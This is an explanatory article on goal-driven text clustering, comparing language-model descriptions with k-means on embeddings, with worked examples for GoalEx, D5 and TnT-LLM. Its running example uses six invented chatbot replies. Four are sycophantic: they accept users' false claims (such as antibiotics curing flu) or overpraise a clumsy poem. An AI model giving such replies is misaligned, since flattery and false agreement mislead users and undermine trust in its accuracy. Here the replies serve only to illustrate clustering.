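# Goal-driven text clustering with descriptions written by language models, compared with clustering embeddings

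## What does it mean to cluster texts by a goal?

Text clustering sorts a collection of texts (a corpus) into groups whose members have something in common, without a predefined list of groups. Companies cluster customer reviews to find out what people complain about, and researchers cluster chatbot conversations that are too numerous for anyone to read. The usual software turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and groups the vectors that lie close together. Since 2023, researchers have also developed a second approach. A user writes what the groups should be about, a language model writes a description of each possible group, and a language model then checks which texts fit which description.

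Both approaches have to deal with the same difficulty, which is that almost any corpus has more than one sensible grouping.

### One corpus, many groupings

Sorting by topic puts a newspaper report of a business deal in Japan with the business news, while sorting by country puts it with other reports from Japan. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) uses this example, in which neither grouping is wrong.

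The statistician Christian Hennig argued in *What are the true clusters?* (2015) that a data set has no unique true clustering, because researchers cluster for different purposes and the purpose determines what should make two objects belong together. He also thought classification should respect distinctions that the world seems to force on us, but even a real distinction may not appear as a cluster. If men and women give much the same answers to an attitude survey, for example, no algorithm will separate the sexes using those answers. In *Cluster validation by measurement of clustering characteristics relevant to the user* (2017), Hennig showed an artificial data set that two standard algorithms divide differently, with each result preferable for a different aim. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters by aggregation of calibrated clustering validity* (2020) concludes that the data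 alone cannot determine the best clustering, so the user has to provide some input.

Six chatbot replies, invented for illustration, show how far apart two reasonable groupings can be.

| | Reply | Topic | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You're right, antibiotics will clear up your flu." | Medicine | Accepts the user's false claim |
| 2 | "Yes, as you say, Napoleon won at Waterloo." | History | Accepts the user's false claim |
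| 3 | "Exactly, a Python list can't change once you've made it. You have a rare gift for this." | Code | Accepts the user's false claim and overpraises the user |
| 4 | "A masterpiece. Don't touch a word." (of a clumsy poem) | Poetry | Overpraises the user's work |
| 5 | "I can't tell you what dose to take. Please ask a doctor." | Medicine | Declines |
| 6 | "I can't help with that script." | Code | Declines |

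Someone who wants to know what people ask the chatbot about will group 1 with 5 and 3 with 6, and leave 2 and 4 by themselves. Someone who wants to know how the chatbot treats people will group 1, 2, 3 and 4 together, because all four are sycophantic (they tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment), and group 5 with 6, because both are refusals. The medical pair and the coding pair each contain one sycophantic reply and one refusal, so even a perfect grouping by topic separates all the replies that the second person wants together.

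If a person asks only to cluster these replies, it is unclear which of the two groupings they want. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, call the desired output "underspecified" in such cases. An algorithm will still return a grouping, and in the usual approach, which one it returns depends on the vectors.

### Embeddings and k-means

An embedding is a vector that a model computes from a text, so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token in its context, and combines these into one vector for the whole text, for instance by averaging them. Developers train most such models on pairs of texts, moving the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. A related pair might be a forum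 post and a comment on it. These nearly always share a subject but may well differ in tone, which is probably one reason general-purpose embeddings tend to group texts by topic.

The commonest way to group the vectors is k-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, $k$, and the algorithm looks for the groups $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

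where $\mu_j$ is the mean of the vectors in group $C_j$. In words, it adds up the squared distance from every vector to the mean of its own group and tries to make the total small. It begins with $k$ provisional means and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each vector to the nearest mean.
2. Recompute each mean from the vectors now assigned to it.

Neither step can raise the total, so the grouping eventually stops changing. The final grouping may not be the best one, so analysts run the procedure from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total.

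Suppose the four replies about medicine and code are embedded in two dimensions, the first for subject and the second for behaviour. Medicine and code lie 10 units apart on the first, while sycophancy and refusal lie 2 units apart on the second. Reply 1 is then at (0, 0), reply 5 at (0, 2), reply 3 at (10, 0) and reply 6 at (10, 2). With $k = 2$, grouping by subject leaves every reply 1 unit from its group's mean, so the squared distances total 4. Grouping by behaviour leaves every reply 5 units from its group's mean, for a total of 100. K-means minimises this total, so the best grouping is by subject. If the two distances were exchanged, it would be by behaviour. The similarity built into the embedding therefore determines the grouping before anyone names the groups.

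The imaginary embedding does contain the behaviour. The second coordinate alone separates sycophancy from refusal without error, but it contributes very little to the distances. Luo and Chatziafratis found the same thing in real embeddings of 2,144 *New York Times* articles labelled by topic and country. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the embedding as its input, and it identified the country with 94 to 96% accuracy, but the clusters did not follow country well. When the researchers used a language model's attention to give more weight to words that bear on location, agreement between clusters and countries rose by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale (the V-measure), while the probe's accuracy changed by no more than a point. So clustering's failure to recover a grouping is weak evidence that the embedding lacks the relevant information.

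The choice of clustering algorithm also affects which groups are found. K-means squares distances, so it penalises groups that are spread out. Hennig gives the example of biological species, which can vary so much in size and range that k-means is unsuitable for finding them.

### Putting the goal into the vector

If the embedding fixes the grouping, one remedy is to tell the embedding model what the grouping is for. An instruction-tuned embedding is a vector computed from a text together with an instruction about what to represent. *One Embedder, Any Task* (Su, Shi et al., 2022) introduced a model of this kind called INSTRUCTOR. It takes the instruction and the text as one string and averages the token vectors, so the same sentence gets different vectors under different instructions. One instruction, for example, is to represent a review "for classifying emotion as positive or negative".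 After training on 330 datasets with instructions attached, INSTRUCTOR scored an average of 45.3 on 11 clustering datasets, compared with 41.6 for the model it was trained from.

But a higher average does not show that the model follows the instruction. Testing this requires embedding the same texts under two instructions and checking whether the groups change. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Answer is All You Need*, ran this test on the *New York Times* articles, once for topic and once for location. INSTRUCTOR scored 49.96, against 50.07 for an ordinary embedding model that received no instruction. Peng and colleagues attributed this result to the limited variety of the training instructions, and proposed treating the instruction as a question and embedding the answer a language model would give. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" get the same answer to "Do they love animals?" and different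 answers to "What animals do they love?", so the similarity between the two sentences changes with the question. The best version of their model scored 64.65 on the articles. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) instead transformed existing generic vectors to fit the instruction.

Current models do much better than INSTRUCTOR. In tests by Luo and Chatziafratis, the small version of Qwen3-Embedding scored 68.4 on the *Times* articles with instructions and 55.9 without. It scored 190 on customer messages that can be compared by emotion or by intent, where a model that ignores the question scores 100 and one that always follows it scores 200. It still failed on a set in which every pair of sentences had its own instruction, scoring slightly below zero on a correlation measure. The researchers speculate that training teaches the model to shift all the texts of a task in one direction rather than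 to pick out the words relevant to a particular question.

Work on search gives further reason for caution. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, gave eight current embedding models about 50 instructions each, some of them irrelevant to the task. Irrelevant instructions regularly did as well as relevant ones. For one of the strongest models on a set of science questions, a string of random keystrokes ranked among the best instructions. The researchers also added paraphrases of the questions to the pool of candidate answers, and found that models could fail to follow even simple instructions, because similarity of meaning could outweigh the relation specified in the instruction. In search, the instruction goes to the query but not to the documents, so these results apply to clustering by analogy at best. But they suggest that an analyst who writes "represent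 the reply by whether it is sycophantic" should check whether the instruction has any effect.

### Grouping first or describing first

Clustering embeddings produces groups without names, even when the embedding follows its instruction perfectly, so someone has to read a sample from each group and say what its members share. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, clusters a model's internal representations of sentences from its reasoning. It runs k-means with 12 clusters on 25,000 sentence vectors, then describes the clusters by comparing them with separate annotations and reading typical sentences. Its quantitative analysis uses only the cluster numbers and does not treat the clusters as meaningful categories. This is careful practice, because k-means does not guarantee that a short description will fit every member of a cluster and nothing outside it.

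Goal-driven clustering reverses the order by writing descriptions before forming groups. It starts from a goal, a plain-language instruction that specifies which property of the texts the clusters should reflect. A language model acting as proposer reads a sample of the texts and writes candidate descriptions. A description is a sentence that defines a category and can be judged true or false of a single text. Wang and colleagues, who formalized the task under the name GoalEx, call it an explanation. "Is about sports" and "has a positive sentiment" are both descriptions, but only the second suits the goal of clustering by sentiment. A language model acting as assigner then decides whether each description fits each text, and these decisions determine the groups.

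For the six replies, the goal might be "group these replies by how the chatbot treats the user". A proposer could offer three descriptions: "accepts a false claim made by the user", "praises the user or the user's work more than it deserves" and "declines to help". The assigner judges each reply against each description, which makes 18 judgments. If all of them are correct, replies 1, 2 and 3 fall under the first description, 3 and 4 under the second, and 5 and 6 under the third. Reply 3 is in two groups, whereas k-means would have put it in only one. A reader can check any judgment by reading one reply and one description.

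The goal leaves some choices open. A different proposer might have written just two descriptions, one for sycophancy and one for refusal, and still served the same goal. The user's goal states whether to cluster by topic or behaviour, which the geometry of the embedding would otherwise determine. The proposer makes the smaller decisions, and mistakes about individual texts come from the assigner.

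Systems differ in how they order the steps. Wang and colleagues' Propose-Assign-Select method for GoalEx ends by choosing a set of descriptions that together cover most texts with little overlap. In Microsoft's TnT-LLM (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes and revises a taxonomy, a set of named and described categories, before the corpus is sorted. Clio, from the AI company Anthropic, is a hybrid that runs k-means on embeddings of model-written summaries and then names the groups.

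### Three measures

These systems can be compared by macro F1, which measures how well a method recovers a known grouping. Each cluster found is paired with a different reference cluster so that the overlaps are as large as possible. Macro F1 is the average of the pairs' F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It isn't corrected for chance. Suppose k-means splits the six replies into medicine and code on one side and history and poetry on the other. Against the reference grouping of sycophancy and refusal, the best pairing gives a macro F1 of 0.67, although the split wasn't based on behaviour. It therefore helps to know the score of a random assignment, which Wang and colleagues report as 27% on a corpus with four topics and 11% on one with 14. A method that finds a different but equally sensible grouping will also score badly, because macro F1 measures only agreement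 with the reference.

Coverage is the share of texts that fit at least one category. Wan and colleagues note that k-means often reaches 100% by design, because it assigns every vector to a group however poorly it fits, so full coverage is weak evidence that k-means has clustered the texts well. They measure their own system's coverage by allowing the answer "Other" and tracking how rarely it occurs.

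Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It equals $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The correction matters most for uncommon categories. If two raters each call 10 replies in 100 sycophantic, they would agree on 82% of the replies by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of only about 0.56. Wan and colleagues count values above 0.4 as moderate agreement and values above 0.6 as substantial. They use kappa to compare human raters with each other and with a language model.

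## How does a model propose, assign and select clusters?

Wang and colleagues built Propose-Assign-Select for GoalEx in 2023. The method takes texts, a goal, and the number of clusters the user wants, $K$. It returns $K$ descriptions, each with the texts that belong under it. In one of their examples, the texts are annotators' comments on machine-written summaries, and the goal is to cluster the comments by why the annotators think a summary is imperfect. One cluster might hold complaints about missing context.

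A good set of clusters must meet three requirements. Each description must be relevant to the goal. It must also be precise, meaning true of the texts in its cluster and false of the rest. Together, the clusters should cover most of the texts and overlap as little as possible. Relevance depends mainly on the proposer, and precision on the assigner. Coverage and overlap depend on a selection step, which uses ordinary optimisation and needs no language model.

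### Proposing descriptions

A large corpus does not fit into one prompt, so the method prompts the proposer with the goal and a random subset of the texts to generate eight descriptions of possible clusters. It repeats this with other random subsets until it has about 30 to 50 descriptions, which takes four to seven prompts.

The proposer usually generates far more than $K$ candidate descriptions. This is useful because a small sample isn't enough to determine how common a category is in the whole corpus, or how much it overlaps with a category from another prompt. With a long list, the proposer doesn't need that information, since the good descriptions only have to be somewhere among the candidates.

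The same division of labour appears in some slightly earlier work on comparing two collections of texts. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) looks for a sentence that is true more often of texts in one collection than in the other. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a goal and called the task D5. (Ruiqi Zhong is also one of the three authors of GoalEx.) A doctor might have patients' reports about drug A and drug B, for example, and want to compare the side effects. In the D5 system, GPT-3 reads samples from both collections and writes 60 hypotheses, such as that patients on drug A more often mention paranoia. A smaller model, Flan-T5, then estimates the validity of each hypothesis $h$:

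$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)],$$

where $T(h,x)$, between 0 and 1, is the model's certainty that $h$ is true of text $x$. The system keeps the hypotheses for which this difference is statistically significant, at a threshold of 0.001. D5 can therefore test every description by itself. GoalEx has only one collection and nothing to compare it with, so it has to judge the descriptions as a set.

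D5 also tests whether putting the goal in the prompt has any effect. Zhong and colleagues generated 300 pairs of collections that differ in two ways. One collection might be in English and mostly about sport, and the other in French and mostly about art. If the goal asks about topic, the answer "is in English" is wrong, even though it is the more obvious difference. The system was correct 12% more often when the prompt included the goal. On real problems, it produced relevant hypotheses 31% more often. The results are from a model that is now several generations old, but they show that the goal steers the proposer.

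The proposer's output also depends on which texts it sees and in what order. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterFusion*, gave GPT-4o the same texts in different orders and asked it for topics. On a set of tweets, clustering accuracy was 71.6% with the texts in random order and 87.1% when they were sorted by the similarity of their embeddings, although the sorted runs varied a good deal. On questions to a bank, accuracy rose less, from 62.7% to 68.3%. Xu and colleagues think the model has trouble connecting related texts that are far apart in a long prompt. Their prompts held thousands of texts, so order may matter less for the smaller subsets in Propose-Assign-Select, but sorting a subset first takes little computation.

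### Assigning texts to descriptions

The assigner then checks every candidate description against every text, with instructions to answer "no" when uncertain. Its answers form a matrix of ones and zeros.

This example reuses the six chatbot replies from the previous section, and the goal is again to group them by how the chatbot treats the user. The proposer has written the same descriptions A, B and C, and a fourth, D, "is polite". An assigner that makes no mistakes would give these 24 answers, one for each pair of reply and description:

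| Reply | A: accepts a false claim | B: overpraises | C: declines | D: is polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flu) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (Waterloo) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (Python list) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (poem) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (dose) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 (script) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Because the assigner judges each description separately, a new candidate adds a column to the matrix without changing the others. The number of questions grows with the number of texts times the number of candidates, so most calls to a model occur at this stage.

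Having the assigner answer "no" when uncertain also tends to make it leave out more texts that belong in a cluster and include fewer that don't. For example, because overpraise shades gradually into ordinary encouragement, its cluster will probably contain the blatant cases and miss some of the mild ones.

### Selecting $K$ descriptions

Selection starts from the matrix. Write $a_{ij} = 1$ if description $j$ fits text $i$, and $s_j = 1$ if the method selects description $j$. The number of selected descriptions that fit text $i$ is then

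$$m_i = \sum_j a_{ij} s_j.$$

Ideally, exactly one selected description fits each text ($m_i = 1$). A text that no selected description fits adds 1 to the loss. A text that more than one fits adds $\lambda$, which the user sets, for each description beyond the first. At $\lambda = 0.5$, two extra descriptions add as much to the loss as one text that no description fits. The method searches for the $K$ descriptions with the smallest total loss.

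Trying every combination is feasible for four candidate descriptions but not for a realistic list, because there are about 537 million ways to choose 8 descriptions from 50. Wang and colleagues instead write the problem as an integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. In such a program, the quantity to be minimised must be a linear function of the variables, some of which must be whole numbers.

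The loss for one text is not linear in $m_i$. It falls from 1 to 0 as $m_i$ goes from 0 to 1, and then rises by $\lambda$ at each step. But it is always the larger of two linear functions, $1 - m_i$ and $\lambda(m_i - 1)$. UCLA's *Lecture 2 Piecewise-linear optimization* gives the usual way to handle such cases, which is to add an auxiliary variable and require it to be at least as large as each of the linear functions. With one auxiliary variable $t_i$ for each text, the problem becomes

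$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_i t_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & t_i \ge 1 - m_i \ \text{ and } \ t_i \ge \lambda (m_i - 1) \ \text{ for every text } i, \\
& \sum_j s_j = K, \qquad s_j \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Since the solver minimises the sum of the $t_i$, each $t_i$ equals the higher of its two lower limits, which is the loss for that text. If no selected description fits the text, the limits are 1 and $-\lambda$, so $t_i = 1$. If one fits, both limits are 0, so $t_i = 0$. If two fit, the limits are $-1$ and $\lambda$, so $t_i = \lambda$.

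When $\lambda = 0$, this is the classical maximum coverage problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. In practice the problem is small, because only the $s_j$ have to be whole numbers, and there are 30 to 50 of them however many texts the corpus contains.

For the six replies and $K = 2$, there are only six pairs to compare.

| Pair | Replies left out | Extra covers | Loss | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
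|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 5, 6 | 1 | $2 + \lambda$ | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A + C | 4 | 0 | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + D | none | 3 | $3\lambda$ | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B + C | 1, 2 | 0 | $2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B + D | none | 2 | $2\lambda$ | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| C + D | none | 2 | $2\lambda$ | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the best pair is A and C, which separates the replies that accept false claims from the refusals and leaves out the reply about the poem. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this pair ties with B and D and with C and D, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ both of those pairs are better.

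### Catch-all descriptions

At a low $\lambda$, the method selects "is polite", which is true of all six replies and so doesn't show how they differ. This happens because the loss depends only on how many selected descriptions fit each text, and a description that fits every text leaves none out. Asking the proposer to stick to the goal might not help, because politeness is one way of treating a user and so fits the goal. The coverage figure wouldn't reveal the problem either, since coverage with D is 100%.

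A higher $\lambda$ discourages such catch-all descriptions but leaves gaps in coverage. A better choice of $K$ can also discourage them. With $K = 3$, the set A, B and C covers every reply once, except for reply 3, which it covers twice, so its loss is $\lambda$, or 0.5 when $\lambda = 0.5$. The best set that includes the catch-all D is B, C and D, with a loss of $4\lambda$, or 2. The set without D therefore has the lower loss at every positive $\lambda$. But the user has to choose $K$ before seeing the clusters, and may have no good way to know that three is the right number for a new corpus.

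Raising $\lambda$ does not always remove a catch-all, either. Once D is in the set, every text that another description fits adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so the descriptions that fit the fewest texts add the least. Suppose the proposer had invented a category that fits none of the replies, such as "threatens the user". Together with D, it would cover every reply exactly once, giving a loss of 0 at any $\lambda$, which is lower than the loss for A and C. The column totals of the matrix show which descriptions fit nearly every text and which fit none, so an analyst can easily remove these before running the selection.

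### Rounds, forced choices and sub-categories

One pass may leave many texts out, since the random subsets may not have contained anything like them. Wang and colleagues therefore run five rounds. In each later round, the proposer writes new descriptions from the texts that the selected descriptions don't yet cover.

In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the selected clusters leave out reply 4, which calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece, so the next round would show that reply to the proposer. The result would depend on how broad the new description is. "Flatters a poet" would fit only reply 4, and no pair that includes it does better than A and C. "Tells the user what they want to hear" would fit replies 1 to 4, and together with C it would cover all six replies exactly once. That pair has a loss of 0, so the selection step would choose it at every $\lambda$, and it is also the grouping that someone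 looking for sycophancy wants. The selection step could not have chosen it earlier because the proposer had not yet written the broader description.

A catch-all also interferes here, because if the first round selects D, no texts are left for the proposer to use in another round.

After the rounds, the assigner chooses one of the selected descriptions for each text, so the final clusters don't overlap, as with k-means. They can then be scored against a reference grouping in which every text has one label, but information is lost when a text fits more than one description. Reply 3 both accepts a false claim and overpraises the user. If the assigner puts it under A, a count of the final clusters will show one case of overpraise instead of two. To measure how often each behaviour occurs, it is better to count from the yes-or-no matrix.

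A forced choice also gives vague descriptions another chance to collect texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tells the model to pick the cluster that suits the text best and adds: "Do not simply choose the most generic cluster." Presumably the researchers had seen models do this or expected them to. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) has the model sort each text into one category or answer "none", which avoids forcing a text into a category it doesn't fit but still allows only one category per text.

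Wang and colleagues obtain sub-categories by applying the whole method again to the texts within a cluster. By default, their software builds two levels with eight clusters at each node. A cluster of sycophantic replies could split into replies that accept falsehoods and replies that praise excessively. Mistakes at the first level carry over to the second, because a sycophantic reply that was placed among the refusals can't be sorted into either of these sub-categories.

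### How much does selection contribute?

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran GoalEx as a baseline for a newer method, using 2,048 texts from each of five corpora with known topics. They also tested a simpler method, which asks a language model for $K$ descriptions and then checks which texts fit. The simpler method had an average F1 of 0.27, and GoalEx had 0.62. In both methods, language models write the descriptions and assign the texts. GoalEx mainly adds a choice among many candidates and a return to the texts that it missed. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two additions, but it suggests that a proposer's first $K$ descriptions are usually a poor set, even when it can produce good ones.

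An experiment with a different selection rule supports the same conclusion. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write candidate descriptions by comparing each text with five others, removed near-duplicates, and then selected from the rest. They tested the output of each stage on news articles, product reviews and encyclopaedia entries with known classes. The procedure did better than directly asking GPT-4o for 50 descriptions only when it included the selection stage.

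With newer models, the proposer is a bigger concern than the assigner. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct list of topics, it sorted 88.8% of the bank questions correctly, but when it had to find the topics itself, the best result was 68.3%. Selection can partly compensate by discarding bad candidates, but it can't add a description that the proposer missed.

### Other rules for choosing descriptions

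The loss in Propose-Assign-Select has no term for how informative a description is, and later methods differ from it mainly in this respect.

Zhong and colleagues treat the descriptions as parameters of a statistical model. For clustering, a description that fits $n$ texts represents a uniform distribution over those texts, so each has probability $1/n$. The loss for a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is $\log n$. A text that fits no description is assigned to a "background cluster" containing all $N$ texts and has a loss of $\log N$. A description that fits every text also gives each a loss of $\log N$, so it does not improve on the background cluster.

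On the six replies with $K = 2$, using natural logarithms, any pair that includes "is polite" has a total loss of at least 8.55, compared with 6.47 for A and C and 6.36 for B and C. This rule therefore rejects the catch-all description without needing a $\lambda$. But it now selects B and C, which leaves replies 1 and 2 in the background, because it favors narrow descriptions and "overpraises" fits only two texts. With $K = 3$, the best set is again A, B and C.

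Their search for descriptions also differs. It temporarily replaces each description with a vector in the same space as the text embeddings and adjusts the vector to reduce the loss. It then sorts a sample of texts by their similarity to the vector and asks a language model what the texts towards the end of the list have in common. The five answers that best match the vector become candidates. The algorithm then repeatedly tries to replace the least useful description in the set. The average F1 on the five corpora was 0.64, compared with 0.56 when the algorithm tried random candidates without using the vectors and 0.53 when it skipped the replacement step.

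The newer method's advantage over GoalEx, 0.64 against 0.62, is too small to mean much. It comes from a single corpus, Bills, where the newer method scored 0.45 and GoalEx 0.33. On the other four taken together, GoalEx was very slightly ahead. The newer method also brings embeddings back into the search. Zhong and colleagues found that it needs informative embeddings to work well, so it may have trouble with a property like sycophancy if the embedding mostly reflects topic. The likelihood also doesn't penalize overlap, so it doesn't directly discourage two descriptions of the same thing, and they report that their descriptions were sometimes redundant.

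Bravansky and colleagues select descriptions by how well they help a language model predict the texts. Their algorithm gives the model the selected descriptions that are true of a text and measures the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The algorithm adds one description at a time, choosing the one that lowers average perplexity most. Descriptions may overlap, so reply 3 could keep both of its labels. The algorithm excludes descriptions that fit fewer than 5% of the texts, a threshold the user can change.

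Prediction is a sensible standard for summarising a corpus, but the clusters that best predict the text may not serve the user's goal. Knowing that a reply is about flu probably makes its words easier to predict than knowing that it is sycophantic. A user who cares about behaviour could therefore still get clusters based on topic, for much the same reason as with k-means.

Löwe and Silcock use language models instead of a formula to choose the categories. Six or seven models read random samples of the corpus and propose categories under different instructions, such as splitting categories finely or merging them when in doubt. Another model combines their lists into one taxonomy. An "auditor" then tries to sort texts that weren't used to write the categories, and a "critic" checks for redundant categories, gaps, and categories that are much broader than the rest. A coordinating model decides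 how to handle each problem. It normally stops when the critic finds no serious problems, more than 85% of the audited texts fit a category, and the average confidence for every category is at least 4 out of 5.

A critic that compares the breadth of categories could reject "is polite" for being vague, which the loss in Propose-Assign-Select cannot do. But an integer program finds a provably best set of clusters for a given matrix and $\lambda$, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The coordinating model's decisions have no such guarantee and may differ in a second run on the same corpus.

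## How does TnT-LLM build a taxonomy for a large corpus?

Propose-Assign-Select asks a model about every pair of text and description, which becomes impractical with millions of texts. Wan and colleagues designed TnT-LLM for corpora of that size. They wanted to sort conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat-based search engine, both by what the user was trying to do (the intent) and by subject (the domain).

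In the first phase, a language model writes a taxonomy from a sample of several thousand conversations. In the second, a language model uses the taxonomy to label a larger sample, and a classifier that needs much less compute learns from those labels to sort the rest.

### Summaries written for a purpose

In the first phase, a model starts by summarising each sampled conversation to a set length, such as 20 words. The prompt states the use case, which has the same role as the goal in GoalEx.

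The use case affects what a summary keeps. For the chatbot reply about Python lists discussed earlier, a summary written to identify topics might be "explains Python lists", while one for identifying behaviour might be "confirms a false claim and flatters the user". Wan and colleagues found summarization especially important for categories that aren't obvious from a text's wording, such as intent. But the later steps use only the summaries, so they can't build a category from anything the summaries omit.

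### Revising one list

The system divides the summaries into batches of 200. A model writes an initial taxonomy from the first batch, as a table of category names and short descriptions. One intent in the final taxonomy is "Technical Assistance and Problem Solving", for users who describe an error and want a diagnosis or a workaround.

For each later batch, an update prompt gives the model the current taxonomy and the new summaries, with instructions to:

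1. evaluate how well the taxonomy fits the new summaries;
2. identify problems and suggest changes;
3. rewrite the taxonomy accordingly.

After the last update, TnT-LLM prompts the model to check the taxonomy's format and quality. The experiment used 60% of 9,592 conversations to learn the taxonomy, so one pass took about 29 batches. An analyst can add sub-categories by repeating the procedure on the texts within each category.

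The prompts also limit the number of categories, which was 10 for intent and 25 for domain. For example, suppose the six replies arrive in batches of two, the use case is how the chatbot treats the user, and the limit is two categories. The first batch contains the reply about flu and the refusal to recommend a dose, so the model writes the categories "accepts a false claim" and "declines to help". The second batch contains the reply about Waterloo and the other refusal, which fit these categories. The last batch contains the Python reply and the reply that calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece. The reply about the poem fits neither category, and the limit prevents the model from adding a third. A good update would broaden the first category to "tells the user what they want to hear", which also covers the reply about the poem.

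Processing the replies in a different order could produce a different taxonomy. If the Python and poem replies came first, the model might write "accepts a false claim" and "overpraises", and would then have to make room for a refusal category. It might merge the first two categories or delete one of them.

GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) finished all ten runs for each taxonomy, while GPT-3.5-Turbo finished only four for the intent taxonomy and one for the domain taxonomy. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed mainly because it kept exceeding the limit when updating the taxonomy, even with up to five retries per prompt. Current models would probably have much less trouble keeping to the limit.

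### The analogy with gradient descent

Wan and colleagues compare the first phase to fitting a mixture model, a standard statistical method of clustering. In a Gaussian mixture, each cluster is a cloud of points with a centre $\mu_k$, a shape $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$, which is the cluster's share of the data. The best parameters $\Theta$ minimise the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k \, \mathcal{N}(x_i; \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

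which is low when every text $x_i$ lies in a dense part of at least one cloud. Stochastic gradient descent reduces this loss by taking a small batch of data at a time and moving the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch:

$$\Theta_{m+1} = \Theta_m - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\Theta_m).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of each step. In the analogy, a summary corresponds to the vector $x_i$, a category's name to the centre of its cloud, and the category's description to the cloud's shape. The first prompt sets the starting parameters, and each update prompt corresponds to a step.

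The analogy explains why the method works in batches, but TnT-LLM differs from gradient descent in several ways. It never computes $\mathcal{L}$. The language model writes its evaluation in words, so no number shows whether an update improved the taxonomy, and there is no gradient to follow. Wan and colleagues assume that the model adjusts the learning rate implicitly, but no setting prevents one unusual batch from changing half the categories. In gradient descent, small steps let the peculiarities of individual batches average out, and the process provably converges under suitable conditions. TnT-LLM has no such guarantee, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reach the best taxonomy overall.

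Nothing in the written taxonomy corresponds to the weights $w_k$ either. Wan and colleagues assume that the language model captures them implicitly, but the table doesn't record how many texts each category has covered. The model therefore has to merge two categories or keep them separate without a record of whether one of them covered a tenth of the earlier conversations or only three conversations.

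To compensate, the system sets aside some summaries for validation. After every few updates, a language model uses these summaries to compare the latest taxonomy with the best one so far, and the system keeps the better one. This can undo a bad update, but it still depends on the model's judgment. The experiment also chose the best of ten complete runs.

### One evolving list or a pool of candidates

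Propose-Assign-Select chooses a subset from a pool of candidate descriptions, whereas TnT-LLM has a single list at any time and keeps rewriting it.

Rewriting lets the model broaden a category as soon as new evidence appears, without needing a proposer to write the broader description as a separate candidate. The update prompt also includes all the categories, so the model can detect when two overlap in meaning or one is much vaguer than the rest.

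The disadvantage is that the list is the only record of earlier batches. If an update deletes a category, the evidence for it is lost unless similar texts appear later. In Propose-Assign-Select, unselected descriptions keep their columns in the matrix, so anyone can rerun the selection with a different number of clusters or overlap penalty. The reasons for TnT-LLM's decisions are also harder to recover. Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents*, criticise it for relying on fixed prompt instructions and not carrying forward the organising principles that emerge as the taxonomy develops. Their system stores these principles and a log of edits with the reasons for them, but it arranges a given list of terms and doesn't discover categories in texts.

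### Training a cheap classifier

Before the second phase, people lightly edited the names and descriptions to make them clearer. GPT-4 then labelled a sample of about 48,000 conversations, giving each a primary intent and a primary domain, plus any other labels that applied.

The researchers trained three kinds of classifier to predict GPT-4's labels from embeddings of the conversations. They computed the embeddings with either OpenAI's ada2 or Instructor-XL, a version of the INSTRUCTOR model. The simplest classifier was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates for each category and favours the category with the highest sum. Once trained, it can classify a new text from its embedding without calling a large language model.

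To test the classifiers, people labelled 400 English conversations. Three annotators read each one, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Method | Intent: accuracy | Intent: macro F1 | Domain: accuracy | Domain: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.655 | 0.640 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| Logistic regression on ada2 | 0.658 | 0.639 | 0.640 | 0.573 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) on ada2 | 0.642 | 0.536 | 0.560 | 0.476 |

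For intent, logistic regression was correct on one more conversation than GPT-4, so the two are effectively tied. Both were about 66% accurate, on a task where the annotators themselves often disagreed. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.56, and the kappa between GPT-4 and the majority label was 0.57.

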